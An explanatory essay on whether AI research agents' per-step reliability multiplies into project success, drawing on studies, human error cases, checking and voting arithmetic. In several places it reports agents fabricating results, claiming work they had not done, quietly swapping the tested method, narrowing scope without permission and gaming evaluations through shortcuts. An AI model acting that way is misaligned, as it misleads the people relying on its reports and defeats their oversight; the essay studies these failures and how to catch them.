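A crash leaves no result, so the project is worth nothing until someone fixes the problem, but it misleads nobody. A silent bug lets the program finish and changes the result by an unknown amount, from nothing to a complete reversal. A fabricated result has no work behind it, so readers have no reason to believe it even if it happens to be right. A poor research choice, such as testing a method only on easy data, can leave every number correct but less useful.

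Silent bugs and fabricated results best fit the picture of a single broken part. A poor choice fits Kremer's broader reading of q as the share of value that survives a step, because the agent completes the step but does it less well than it could have.

When an automated agent works around an obvious fault, it can introduce one that readers could easily miss. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe four attempts at the AI laboratory Lossfunk to turn a machine-learning idea into a paper. Six agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro did the planning and evaluation, and Claude Code wrote and ran the experiments. In one project, training hit computing limits after only 1% of its steps, so the coding agent replaced the method under test with a simpler, standard one. This got around the limits, but the experiment no longer tested the original idea.

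### A mirror image and a spreadsheet

In 2001, the structural biologist Geoffrey Chang and a colleague published the structure of MsbA, a protein that moves fatty molecules across bacterial membranes. Five years later, a Swiss group published a quite different structure for a related protein. Chang then discovered that a data-processing program in his laboratory had swapped two columns of numbers, which turned the map of the protein into its mirror image. His group had used the same program on other proteins, and the mistake led to five retractions. In December 2006, Greg Miller reported in *Science* that more than 300 publications had cited the MsbA paper, and that researchers whose experiments contradicted it had struggled to publish their work.

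This case is very close to the O-ring model. One faulty program made the published structures worthless, and the structures also did harm because people believed them. But the loss was temporary. The program had not damaged the X-ray measurements, and Chang's group published revised structures of MsbA in 2007.

The economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff made a mistake that did less damage. In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), they reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year. Three years later, Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin found that a formula in the spreadsheet had left out five of the 20 countries. They calculated that average growth in the high-debt group was 2.2%.

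The formula error alone accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the difference. Most of the rest came from decisions about which years to include and how to weight the countries. Reinhart and Rogoff had given each country equal weight, so one bad year in New Zealand counted as much as 19 years in Britain. They accepted that the formula was wrong but defended the weighting.

Even after the corrections, countries with debt above 90% of GDP grew more slowly than those with debt between 60% and 90%, which averaged 3.2%. The corrections therefore overturned the paper's claim that growth turns negative above 90%, but not its claim that growth tends to be lower there. Because the same error can invalidate one conclusion and matter little to another, q depends on the conclusion as well as on the step.

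A laboratory also gains more by preventing errors when those errors are more severe. Suppose an agent makes an error at 5% of steps. If every error is fatal, ten-step projects keep 60% of their value on average. If only one error in five is fatal and each of the others reduces a project's value by 20%, projects keep 83% on average. Reducing the error rate to 1% would then raise output by 16%, compared with 51% if every error were fatal.

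### Crashes and invented results

Crashes seem to be a small part of the problem for current agents. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credits for experiments. It repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and got past every technical obstacle except a bug in the agent software, which the researchers had to fix.

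*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* provides similar evidence from a much larger sample. Its 100 tasks come from published research in seven scientific fields. Eight combinations of model and agent software each attempted every task once, and an AI judge searched the files from all 800 runs for 45 kinds of fault. The judge recorded 12,712 instances, and 7.9% of them were engineering problems such as crashes and numerical errors.

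Invented results are harder to count because studies define them differently. *MLR-Bench* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on research topics from machine-learning workshops. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), who have since made a newer measurement, report in *Into the Unknown* that *MLR-Bench* found fabricated or invalid results in roughly 80% of the tasks given to coding agents.

Lee and colleagues asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, in fields from quantum computing to materials science. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed directions that nobody had yet published and listed the conditions a good follow-up had to meet. The agents knew the conditions, had no time limit and could return to their work up to five times. None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions. The papers in 114 submissions failed at least one condition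 on honesty, and 68 claimed work the agent had not completed.

These rates vary widely between models. By this count, one of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers contained false claims of completed work, compared with 12 of Kimi K3's. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its lower count may partly reflect leniency towards its own work.

All three 2026 studies included Claude Opus 4.8, but their findings differed widely. The judge in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* found invented results in only 3 of the model's 100 runs, but Lee and colleagues found false claims of completed work in 9 of its 15 papers. In the NeurIPS experiment, its subagents (copies to which it delegated parts of the work) invented or misrepresented results five times. The main agent, which had instructions to check what they sent back, caught all five.

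Much of this difference probably comes from definitions. Reporting numbers from an experiment that never took place is less common than claiming to have finished a task or followed a procedure. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* separates invented results from claims that no run supports, and finds such unsupported claims in 60.5% of cases across all systems. It also finds that invented results are much rarer in the strongest systems, while unsupported claims are about equally common in every system.

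Some fabricated steps do more damage than others. If an agent says it repeated an experiment five times but repeated it only four, the result is slightly weaker than it looks. If it invents the main table, the result has no support. A count of fabricated steps therefore cannot show how many projects are spoiled unless someone also judges what each step was supporting.

A correct answer can have almost no scientific value. In one of the 800 runs, the task was to learn from data how to solve a family of equations. The agent noticed that the instructions gave the exact solution to one of them and submitted that solution without using the training data. Its error was close to zero, so an evaluation that compared only final answers would have counted the run as a success.

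### When one step is enough

A single bad step sometimes ruins the conclusion. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could rediscover the findings of 30 published papers on the behaviour of language models. Each agent received a research question and the data, but not the original design or the answer. Four agents attempted every question three times, mostly in August 2025, using models now more than a year old. The score combines the share of an agent's claims that match the paper with the share of the paper's findings that the agent recovers. The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 46.7 out of 100.

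In one of the 30 papers, researchers tested whether language models treat patients differently by race. They removed every sign of race from a set of clinical notes, added back a single racial label and compared the model's predictions. All four agents skipped the removal step and added labels to notes that still contained other clues. None averaged more than 34.2 on this task, and two scored zero in every run. Their experiments could not isolate the effect of race, however well they wrote the code and analysed the numbers. This is good evidence that some steps are essential.

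Some of the other scores also look all-or-nothing. On Awareness Detection, Claude Code averaged 66.7 with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two runs scoring 100 and one scoring 0 would give. But on its median task, the standard deviation was only 37% of the average score, which suggests that partly right answers were common. Most of these tasks therefore seem better described by the share of value that survives than by success or failure.

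*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* describes another case, in which an agent compared simple models with a neural network for forecasting the energy used to heat and cool buildings. The best simple model beat the network by 22.4%, but the network had learned almost nothing. It explained about 8% of the variation in the data, while the agent noted that more than 60% was typical. In its own review, the agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable", but the abstract still opened with it. The rest of the work was careful, and retraining one network might have made the comparison meaningful.

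A failure blamed on one step may have other causes, though. Trehan and Chopra say that a single error set off the collapse of one of their three failed projects. The agent made a mistake in a baseline called Dreamer, a system that learns by trial and error, and kept simplifying the experiment instead of finding the cause. But fixing that mistake would have left two other problems. The plan assumed that Dreamer could learn from a fixed set of recordings, when it has to gather new experience as it learns, and the agent had chosen a baseline that did not suit the task.

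One bad part can also dominate a project whose parts add up. In another of the 800 runs, an agent had to solve six related physics problems and was scored on its average improvement over a reference method. It beat the reference on four of the six, but a score of −12.1 on one problem pulled the average down to about −2. After one failed attempt to fix that problem, the agent raised its score on another, where it already beat the reference, from 0.38 to 0.79, which added only 0.07 to the average. The result resembles weakest-link production, even though the score was a plain average, because one problem could lower the average far more than any of the others could raise it.

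### Many faults in the same project

Most failed projects in these studies contain several faults. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, the average run had 16 of the 45 kinds of fault, and even the best system averaged 14. If several faults were fatal, repairing one would not save the project. For a project with 16 faults to keep half its value, each fault could remove only about 4% of what remained.

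One mistake can add several faults to this count, so a count of 16 does not mean that agents made 16 separate mistakes. The broken neural network, for example, could count as a bad baseline, an unsupported conclusion, an exaggerated claim and a flaw that the agent found but did not correct. That last kind was the most common, appearing in 82.5% of runs. On a sample of 50 runs, the judge agreed well with human experts about whether each fault was present, but the comparison did not cover how much each fault mattered.

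The failed papers in *Into the Unknown* also tend to have more than one problem. Among the 114 that broke an honesty condition, 90 described something different from what the code did, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the records, and 68 claimed work that was not complete. That is 243 problems in total, an average of just over two per failed paper.

To see how this happened, the researchers read the logs of 64 runs. In 58 of them, the agent accepted a weak check as proof that its work was good enough, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. In 34, it noticed that it had not met a requirement but reported the shortfall or settled for a poor solution instead of trying again. In 21, it reduced the scope of the project without permission. Many runs had more than one of these problems.

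A small omission can survive repeated checks. In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of mathematical function at two settings, but the list of experiments in its launch program included only one of the settings. The agent used the same list to check whether everything had finished, so it counted all 41 experiments as complete even though four of the planned ones had never started. The error in the list and the failure to notice it had the same cause, so multiplying their separate probabilities would greatly underestimate the chance of both happening.

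Some evidence from tasks other than research suggests that failed attempts often contain several harmful steps. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, studied 88 failed attempts at tasks that required an agent to use software tools, and marked every uncorrected error that had contributed to the failure. A step picked at random from a failed attempt had a 28% chance of being marked. When GPT-5 was asked to find the marked steps, 22% of its choices were correct, which is no better than picking at random.

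Studies that use language models to decide where a project went wrong call for some caution. Wang and colleagues had a model trace each wrong or missing claim to the stage where the error first arose, then checked its answers themselves. They found that most errors arose in planning and drawing conclusions, and fewer in writing and running code. On ten extra tasks, some of which needed heavier computing, a larger share came from writing and running code. Because this method assigns each error to one stage, it is better at finding where problems begin than at showing whether several of them were needed to ruin the result.

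### Papers with nothing broken

The agent failed in a different way on the two NeurIPS questions. The original authors reviewed its papers and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The code worked, the final drafts contained none of the invented results, and the starting hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas. But the agent gave up its most ambitious ideas within the first ten hours, after testing them on small datasets it had made up or picked by hand. It then spent days collecting more evidence for the modest negative findings that remained.

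AI reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses that the human experts later raised. The agent usually responded by adding caveats or narrowing its claims. It also left more than half of its $3,000 unspent on both projects. A second experiment, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, used up its model budget in just over two days but had many of the same weaknesses.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them less open to a different approach. The agent had to write a paper, so it may have published negative findings that a human researcher would have dropped. But the reviewers' complaints about badly chosen data and overly general conclusions would be serious in any review.

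Neither paper was completely worthless. One reviewer was interested in a finding that training a model on only the style of harmful answers did not make it behave badly in general. Both papers ran onto a tenth page. This did not affect the science, but NeurIPS allows only nine pages and would have rejected both papers without review.

These papers give more support to reading q as the share of value a step keeps than to the idea that one failed step ruins a project. If each of ten steps keeps 85% of a project's value, the project keeps only 20%, even though no step has failed. Improving every step to 90% would raise the project's value by 77%. Mediocre work across all the steps can therefore produce the steep gains of the O-ring model, but only if the losses multiply.

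The reviews do not show that reviewers judge a paper by its lowest score. One paper scored 2 out of 4 for quality, 1 for clarity, 2 for significance and 3 for originality, and the other scored 1, 2, 2 and 2. Both averages are 2 or lower, so a reviewer would probably have rejected both papers whether they averaged the scores or went by the lowest one.

The follow-up papers in *Into the Unknown* show both dishonesty and mediocrity. According to the judge, 120 of the 135 did not follow the required method, and 104 had inadequate analysis or explanation. But only 83 missed the scientific targets. The other 52 may contain useful results, even though they failed other conditions. For example, many papers lacked required records, such as a plan written before the tests, which makes their results harder to trust but doesn't make them wrong.

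The one success in the Lossfunk trials also began with an idea that did not work. Trehan and Chopra had an agent test whether a technique for spotting made-up answers could also detect attempts to get around a model's safety training. The technique could not do so reliably, and the paper explained why. Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference for research led by AI, accepted the paper as one of 48 from 254 submissions. A wrong hypothesis therefore need not spoil a project if the test is sound.

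The agents needed human help with this paper, however. People chose which ideas to pursue and toned down exaggerated claims in the draft. At one stage the experiments produced meaningless output, and the agents did not notice until a person stepped in. One success in four therefore does not show how often agents succeed alone, and four projects would be too few to estimate that anyway.

### Comparing the steps with the whole

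None of these studies measures the success rate of each step and compares the product of those rates with the success rate of whole projects. The closest comparison comes from *Into the Unknown*, where three of the nine agents wrote at least one paper that met all the honesty conditions.

| Agent | Honesty conditions met | Papers that met them all | Number of independent conditions that would give this rate |
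|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 73% | 14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 27% | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 40% | 8 |

GPT-6 Astra failed about one condition in 45, but more than one paper in four. Small failure rates add up quickly, as the O-ring model predicts. The last column gives the power to which the first percentage must be raised to get the second. All three agents faced the same conditions, so if failures were independent and equally likely for every condition, this power would be the same for all of them. It is nearly the same for the first two. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures seem to fall in fewer papers, but with only 15 papers per agent, this could be chance.

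This is weak evidence that research itself follows the O-ring formula. The conditions are checks on a finished paper, and one bad step can violate several of them. The requirement that a paper meet every condition is also a scoring rule of the benchmark. Under such a rule, any list of conditions will produce a result resembling the O-ring formula's product, even if a paper that misses one condition is still valuable.

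Under a looser rule that requires a paper to meet only 90% of the conditions in each group, the share of GPT-6 Astra's papers that count as complete rises from 7% to 53%, and the share that meet the scientists' standard for success rises from zero to 27%. The earlier zero is therefore partly due to the strictness of the rule.

A better test would measure each step separately, with sound inputs, and then have experts judge the value of complete projects. Researchers could also repair one step in a failed project, redo the steps that depend on it, and see how much of the project's value they recover. Yeh and colleagues point out that this is hard with agents' work in general, because the people marking errors cannot look up the correct action or rerun the task from that point.

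Correcting a bad step may be easier in computational research, where the code and data are still available. Herndon, Ash and Pollin corrected the problems they saw in Reinhart and Rogoff's calculation and worked out the effect of each one.

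## Checks, retries and redundancy within a project

A mistake at one step does little harm if someone notices it and redoes the step before later steps use the result. The fourth premise of the reliability argument is that this does not happen. The fifth is that extra attempts cannot make up for a lack of quality. This premise can also fail within a single project if several agents do the same step and compare their answers.

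### A step with a check

Suppose an agent gets a step wrong with probability e, and a check catches the error with probability d. Whenever the check catches an error, the agent does the step again. An attempt can be right (probability 1 − e), wrong but accepted (e(1 − d)), or sent back (ed). Attempts that go back only lead to further attempts, so the reliability of the finished step is:

(1 − e) / ((1 − e) + e(1 − d))

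If each step has a 5% error rate and a check catches 80% of errors, each finished step is about 99% reliable, and the success rate of a ten-step project rises from 60% to 90%. The agent makes only 4% more attempts than it would without checks. If the check catches only 20% of errors, the project's success rate is 66%.

| Share of errors caught | Sound projects, 95% per attempt | Sound projects, 99% per attempt | Gain from the better agent |
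|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 90% | 51% |
| 20% | 66% | 92% | 39% |
| 50% | 77% | 95% | 23% |
| 80% | 90% | 98% | 9% |
| 95% | 97% | 99% | 2% |

The last column matters most for the claim that reliability multiplies output. Good checks and good agents remove many of the same errors, so a laboratory with good checks gains much less from a better agent. But the gain is still large in long projects. With 100 steps and a check that catches 80% of errors, the better agent raises the success rate from 35% to 82%. If better checks lead laboratories to attempt longer projects, as Kremer's model would suggest, reliability could again bring steep gains.

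The formula assumes that the check never rejects good work. If it rejected a fifth of correct results while still catching 80% of errors, the success rate would fall only from 90% to 88%, but the average step would take 1.3 attempts instead of 1.04. A check that rejected good and bad work equally often would add attempts without raising the success rate.

The formula also allows unlimited retries, but one is nearly enough. If projects stop when the check rejects a second attempt, 89% are still sound.

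A more doubtful assumption is that every retry has the same 95% chance of success as the first attempt. Suppose instead that the agent always succeeds at 95% of steps and cannot do the other 5% at all. Each wrong attempt at an impossible step has a 20% chance of getting past the check. After three attempts, the chance that one has got through is 49%, and after ten it is 89%. With unlimited retries, a wrong result on an impossible step eventually gets through, and the project success rate is back at 60%. It would be better for the agent to stop after a few rejections and ask a person, because a stopped project does not give anyone a wrong result.

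### Voting among several attempts

When nobody can tell from a single result whether it is wrong, a laboratory can have several agents do the step and accept the answer that most of them give. If each of three independent attempts is wrong with probability η, the chance that at least two are wrong is 3η² − 2η³. For a 5% error rate, this is about 0.7%, which raises the success rate of the ten-step chain to 93%.

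Three attempts at a task, each 95% reliable, are together as reliable as one attempt at 99.3%. This goes against Kremer's assumption that quantity cannot replace quality within a chain. A check that caught 86% of the errors in a single attempt would achieve about the same reliability without tripling the work.

John von Neumann (1952) worked out this arithmetic for computing machines in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures published in 1956. He observed that unless some mechanism controls them, small errors build up in a long chain of components until the final output is irrelevant. He proposed feeding the same information into several identical machines and accepting the majority's answer.

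The formula for three attempts holds only if their errors are independent. Otherwise, von Neumann could guarantee only that the chance of a wrong result was no higher than the sum of the separate chances of error. The component that counts the votes can also fail, and the output cannot be more reliable than that component. If each vote-counting component fails at least one time in six, repeated voting does not help, and the chance that the output is right drifts towards one half.

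In research, the equivalent of the vote counter is whoever decides whether three answers agree. That decision is easy when the answers are numbers but harder when they are paragraphs of interpretation. If it went wrong 1% of the time, the ten-step chain would succeed 84% of the time instead of 93%.

How often the agents vote also matters, because frequent votes stop errors before they accumulate. If three agents each carried out all ten steps and voted only on the conclusion, the success rate would be just 65% for a yes-or-no question.

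Voting lowers accuracy when most attempts are wrong in the same way. Liang's simulations assume that agents get novel decisions right 30% of the time. If there are only two possible answers, a majority vote among three attempts would be right only 22% of the time. With many possible answers, the right one might still win if the wrong votes were split among the others.

### A million steps without an error

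In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting about as frequently as possible. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In earlier tests, language models nearly always failed beyond five or six disks.

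MAKER used a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, for each vote on each move. The model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

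With an error rate of one in 1,000, a run with one attempt per move would almost certainly contain an error. A lead of two votes would give about a 35% chance of finishing without an error, and a lead of three, which MAKER used, would give a 99.9% chance. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For the ten-step chain at 95%, a lead of three would also raise the success rate to 99.9%, using about 3.3 attempts per step on average.

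The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Every move has one right answer, so the system can count votes by exact match. Voting requires the right answer to be more likely than any wrong one. A short description of the position also contains everything the next call needs. Above all, the researchers supplied the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution, which they tested, from "insights" such as ideas and plans, which they left mostly to future work. They also accept that a simple program can solve the puzzle.

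Copying figures from a published table, converting files to a standard format and launching a fixed list of experiments all have definite answers, and an agent can do them in small pieces. A laboratory could also write an ordinary program for most of these steps. When agents choose a hypothesis or decide what a surprising result means, however, they may give different defensible answers, and the most common answer may just be the most conventional.

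Errors were not fully independent even in this puzzle. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice. But over the full million moves, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independence would predict, especially when the system accepted very long or badly formatted answers. Discarding such answers reduced the problem. One move still needed 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason.

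### When attempts share a mistake

Suppose half of an agent's 5% error rate comes from causes that affect all three attempts at once, such as an ambiguous instruction. Voting would then raise the success rate of the ten-step chain to 76% instead of 93%, and extra votes could never raise it above 78%. If the attempts always made the same errors, voting would leave the rate at 60%. The Challenger's two O-rings also shared a cause of failure.

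The classic test of whether separate attempts fail independently is a software experiment. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and then the researchers ran all 27 on a million more.

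Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, including two tests on which eight failed, according to Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). If their failures had been independent, two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, more than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle at one of them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0. The researchers did not blame the instructions, which had already been through an earlier experiment. One of their suggestions was that testing removes unusual mistakes more easily than common misconceptions. If so, the errors that survive a laboratory's first round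 of checks may be the ones that voting is least able to correct.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the initial tests. More than half of these then ran a million tests without failing. But at least two programs failed together on 429 of the tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometric. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs used the circle through all three, which is not always the smallest one that contains them.

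Voting still reduced failures, from 387 tests for the average program to 131 for the average group of three. If failures had been independent, the average group would have failed fewer than one test, so shared mistakes eliminated most of the possible benefit. The worst single program failed 10,469 tests and the worst group failed 419, which suggests that voting removed faults unique to one program but not the common misunderstanding.

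Using different agent systems made failures only modestly less similar. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, 65% of those from the same system failed exactly the same tests, compared with 55% of those from different systems. Ron and colleagues studied only one problem, but it is a small programming task with definite answers, for which voting should work relatively well.

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes when answering questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. On the second, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. More accurate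 models agreed on more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

These percentages describe only the questions that both models got wrong, so they do not show how often a majority would fail. Faulty answer keys could also explain some of the agreement among the best models, because good models would tend to give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. But agreement on wrong answers makes errors harder to catch by comparing one model's work with another's. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the others, it scored weaker models too highly, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

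Newer measurements give similar results. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models labelled about 1,000 items, and their combined votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Using models from several companies may not help either, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that model judges from different providers are about as correlated as those from the same provider.

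In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Shared errors are one reason, since models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Giving weak models the same vote as strong ones would also lower the majority's accuracy below the best model's.

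Repeated attempts by a single model have a similar limit. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), on competition mathematics, gives a formula for the number of independent votes that N correlated ones are worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between errors. If ρ is 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 3.3. Telling the model to use a different strategy on each attempt did not reduce the correlation.

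A large vote can reach the right answer even when voters' errors are correlated. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, with enough voters, the majority's error rate settles at the probability that a shared cause makes a typical voter more likely to be wrong than right. A large enough vote therefore still succeeds if shared causes make voters less accurate but leave them more likely to be right than wrong. This may explain why voting worked so well for the Towers of Hanoi, where an occasional slip on an easy move is unlikely to recur in most attempts. A model that misunderstands a hard problem, however, will probably misunderstand it again.

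In research, voting should therefore help more with copying errors than with data leakage. An agent that misses an overlap between two datasets once may miss it every time, and so may the agent that checks its work.

### Checks that can catch invented results

Crashes are the easiest errors to catch. If every error were a crash and the agent could always fix it, d would be close to one and the O-ring calculation would hardly matter. Invented results are much harder to catch. The agent may have produced a number because the paper needed one of that size, so checking whether it looks reasonable may not expose it.

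Comparing several attempts at the same task might expose some fabricated results, because agents that make up figures independently are unlikely to choose exactly the same ones. But results from real experiments also vary from run to run, so the comparison has to allow for some difference, and a plausible fabricated figure may fall within that range.

Rerunning the code to see whether it produces the same number is a more direct check. Agents are now good at this. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the code and data from published papers and asked them to reproduce the results. The best agent succeeded at all 39 tasks in a corrected set, and the next four each succeeded at 97%. But results depended heavily on the software around the model. GPT-5.4 scored 95% with one agent program and 51% with another.

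A rerun can also go wrong without anyone noticing. When Nadgir and colleagues read the agents' logs, they found 20 tasks with shortcuts in the original version of the test, such as finding the answer in an existing file without running anything. A laboratory that uses an agent to verify results should therefore delete the old outputs first, because the agent may otherwise copy the number it is meant to check.

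For experiments that are too expensive to repeat, a program can trace each number in the paper back to the log of the run that produced it. The log has to come from the computer system, because an agent that wrote its own log could invent both the log and the number. The trace also has to continue back to the original data. If the code used placeholder data, as in some cases that *SciIntegrity-Bench* describes, the number would still match a genuine log.

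Neither method can show that the experiment was the right one. If Chang's laboratory had rerun its faulty program, it would have obtained the same mirror image. A second program written from scratch would probably have exposed the swapped columns, because a different programmer would be unlikely to make the same mistake. It might not have exposed a misconception that both programmers shared.

Suppose that, of every five errors an agent makes, two are crashes, one is an invented result and two are mistakes in the method. At 95% reliability per attempt, catching every crash would raise the success rate of a ten-step project from 60% to 73%. Catching every invented result as well would raise it to 81%. The remaining errors would all be mistakes in the method, and finding those requires someone to read the code and question the design.

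## Whether many projects can make up for unreliable ones

The fifth premise of the reliability argument is that a laboratory whose agents often spoil their projects cannot make up for this by running more projects and keeping only the best results. Whether the premise is right depends on how much the best result matters compared with the rest, and on whether anyone can tell which result is best.

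### When only the best attempt counts

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared ways that people's separate efforts can combine into something the whole community shares. Economists usually add the efforts together. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only the smallest contribution, and under the best-shot rule it gets the largest. Hirshleifer expects best-shot production when there is a single overwhelmingly important prize that anyone's effort might win. Cornes (2007) also allows for "better-shot" cases, in which small contributions still count, but less than large ones.

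The psychologist Adam Mastroianni makes a similar distinction on his blog, Experimental History. He calls food safety a weak-link problem because one contaminated product can kill someone, and music a strong-link problem because people listen to what they like and ignore the rest. He thinks science is like music because theories that explain the world better tend to survive, so bad research hardly matters in the long run. He therefore objects to peer review, which he thinks keeps out some of the best work along with the worst.

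The view that one great project can make up for a hundred ruined ones is compatible with the O-ring model, in which one bad step can ruin a project.

Suppose 2% of sound projects produce a major finding and spoiled projects produce nothing. With ten steps, each 95% reliable, 100 projects have a 70% chance of producing at least one major finding. At 99% reliability, the chance is 84%, but a laboratory could also reach 84% by running 151 projects with the less reliable agents. With 1,000 projects, either kind of agent is almost certain to produce a major finding, so better agents add almost nothing if one finding is enough.

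But laboratories often need more than one good answer. One of Mastroianni's readers, who uses research papers at work, replied that science is also an "average-level" problem, because people rely on it to answer many small empirical questions. A company that trains AI models has to settle hundreds of such questions about data and training settings, and a brilliant answer to one does not correct wrong answers to the others.

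Mastroianni also accepts that frauds can mislead people for a time, that bad ideas use up resources, and that sorting good ideas from bad can take longer than a human lifetime. Chang's group took five years to discover that its protein structures were mirror images. Automated projects could build a great deal on a wrong result in that time.

### Telling discoveries from mistakes

Choosing the best result helps only if the laboratory can tell which results are real. Suppose it runs 1,000 ten-step projects. As before, 2% of sound projects produce a major finding, but now 10% of spoiled projects also seem to produce one.

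| | 95% reliability per step | 99% reliability per step |
|---|---|---|
| Sound projects | 599 | 904 |
| Real findings | 12 | 18 |
| False findings | 40 | 10 |
| Share of claimed findings that are real | 23% | 65% |

The better agents produce 51% more real findings, as in the earlier calculations, and about three quarters fewer false ones. Running 2,000 projects with the worse agents would produce 24 real findings and 80 false ones, so the share would still be 23%. If p is the project success rate, s is the share of sound projects with a real finding and f is the share of spoiled projects with a false one, the share of claims that are real is:

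ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Running more projects produces more discoveries, but it does not make any particular claim more believable, because the number of projects does not appear in this formula.

The 10% is an assumption, and no published study seems to have measured the actual rate. It could well be higher than the 2% for sound projects, because major findings are rare and silent errors such as leakage make results look better than they are. But if most spoiled projects crashed or gave dull results, there would be fewer false findings. If sound and spoiled projects claimed major findings equally often, 60% of claims would be real with the worse agents and 90% with the better ones.

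Reliability matters even more if the laboratory has little time for checking. Suppose its researchers can properly check 28 claims. With the better agents, they can check every claim and confirm all 18 real findings. With the worse agents, they can check only about half of the 52 claims and will confirm about six real findings. The better agents then produce almost three times as many confirmed findings, although only 51% more real ones.

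### False findings in human research

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, made a similar calculation for medicine. Let R be the number of true hypotheses for each false one that researchers test. Let 1 − β be the chance that a study detects a true one, and α the chance that it reports a false one as true, which is usually 5%. Without bias, the share of reported findings that are true is:

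(1 − β)R / ((1 − β)R + α)

In one of his examples, researchers test 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia. Ten variants are actually linked to it, and the study has a 60% chance of detecting each one. A finding that barely passes the usual threshold then has about a 12 in 10,000 chance of being true. If bias turns a tenth of the negative results into positive ones, the chance falls to 4.4 in 10,000.

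Some of these false findings would appear even if nobody made a mistake. Suppose perfectly reliable agents test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 25 are true, and detect 80% of the true ones. At the usual 5% significance threshold, they would report 20 real findings and about 49 false ones. To fix this, the laboratory would have to set a stricter threshold or repeat the experiments, because the agents are already perfectly reliable.

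Ioannidis's bias term, u, is closer to the idea of a spoiled project. It is the share of negative results that researchers report as positive because of flawed designs, selective reporting and similar problems. In a comment on his paper, Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed that false claims were more common than many people suspected, but found his argument partly circular. They said that his model allows no study to provide more than modest evidence. Ioannidis (2007) denied this and replied that, because of bias, the share of findings that are true could not exceed R/(R + u) even if there were no statistical errors. If R is one true hypothesis for every ten false ones and u is 10%, that limit is 50%.

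The charge of circularity also applies to the 1,000-project example, since its result follows from the assumed 2% and 10%. The example shows how reliability affects the share of findings that are real, but it does not estimate that share for any actual laboratory.

Running more projects can even lower the share of positive results that are correct if the projects test the same hypotheses. Suppose ten teams test one hypothesis, each with a 60% chance of detecting it if it is true and a 5% chance of reporting it if it is false. The chance that at least one team reports success is almost 100% if the hypothesis is true, but 40% if it is false. A laboratory that ran ten agents on every question and kept any positive result would have the same problem.

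Ioannidis also warns that very large effects may be signs of large bias. This is a serious problem for best-shot research, because the most impressive of 1,000 results may be the one with the worst mistake.

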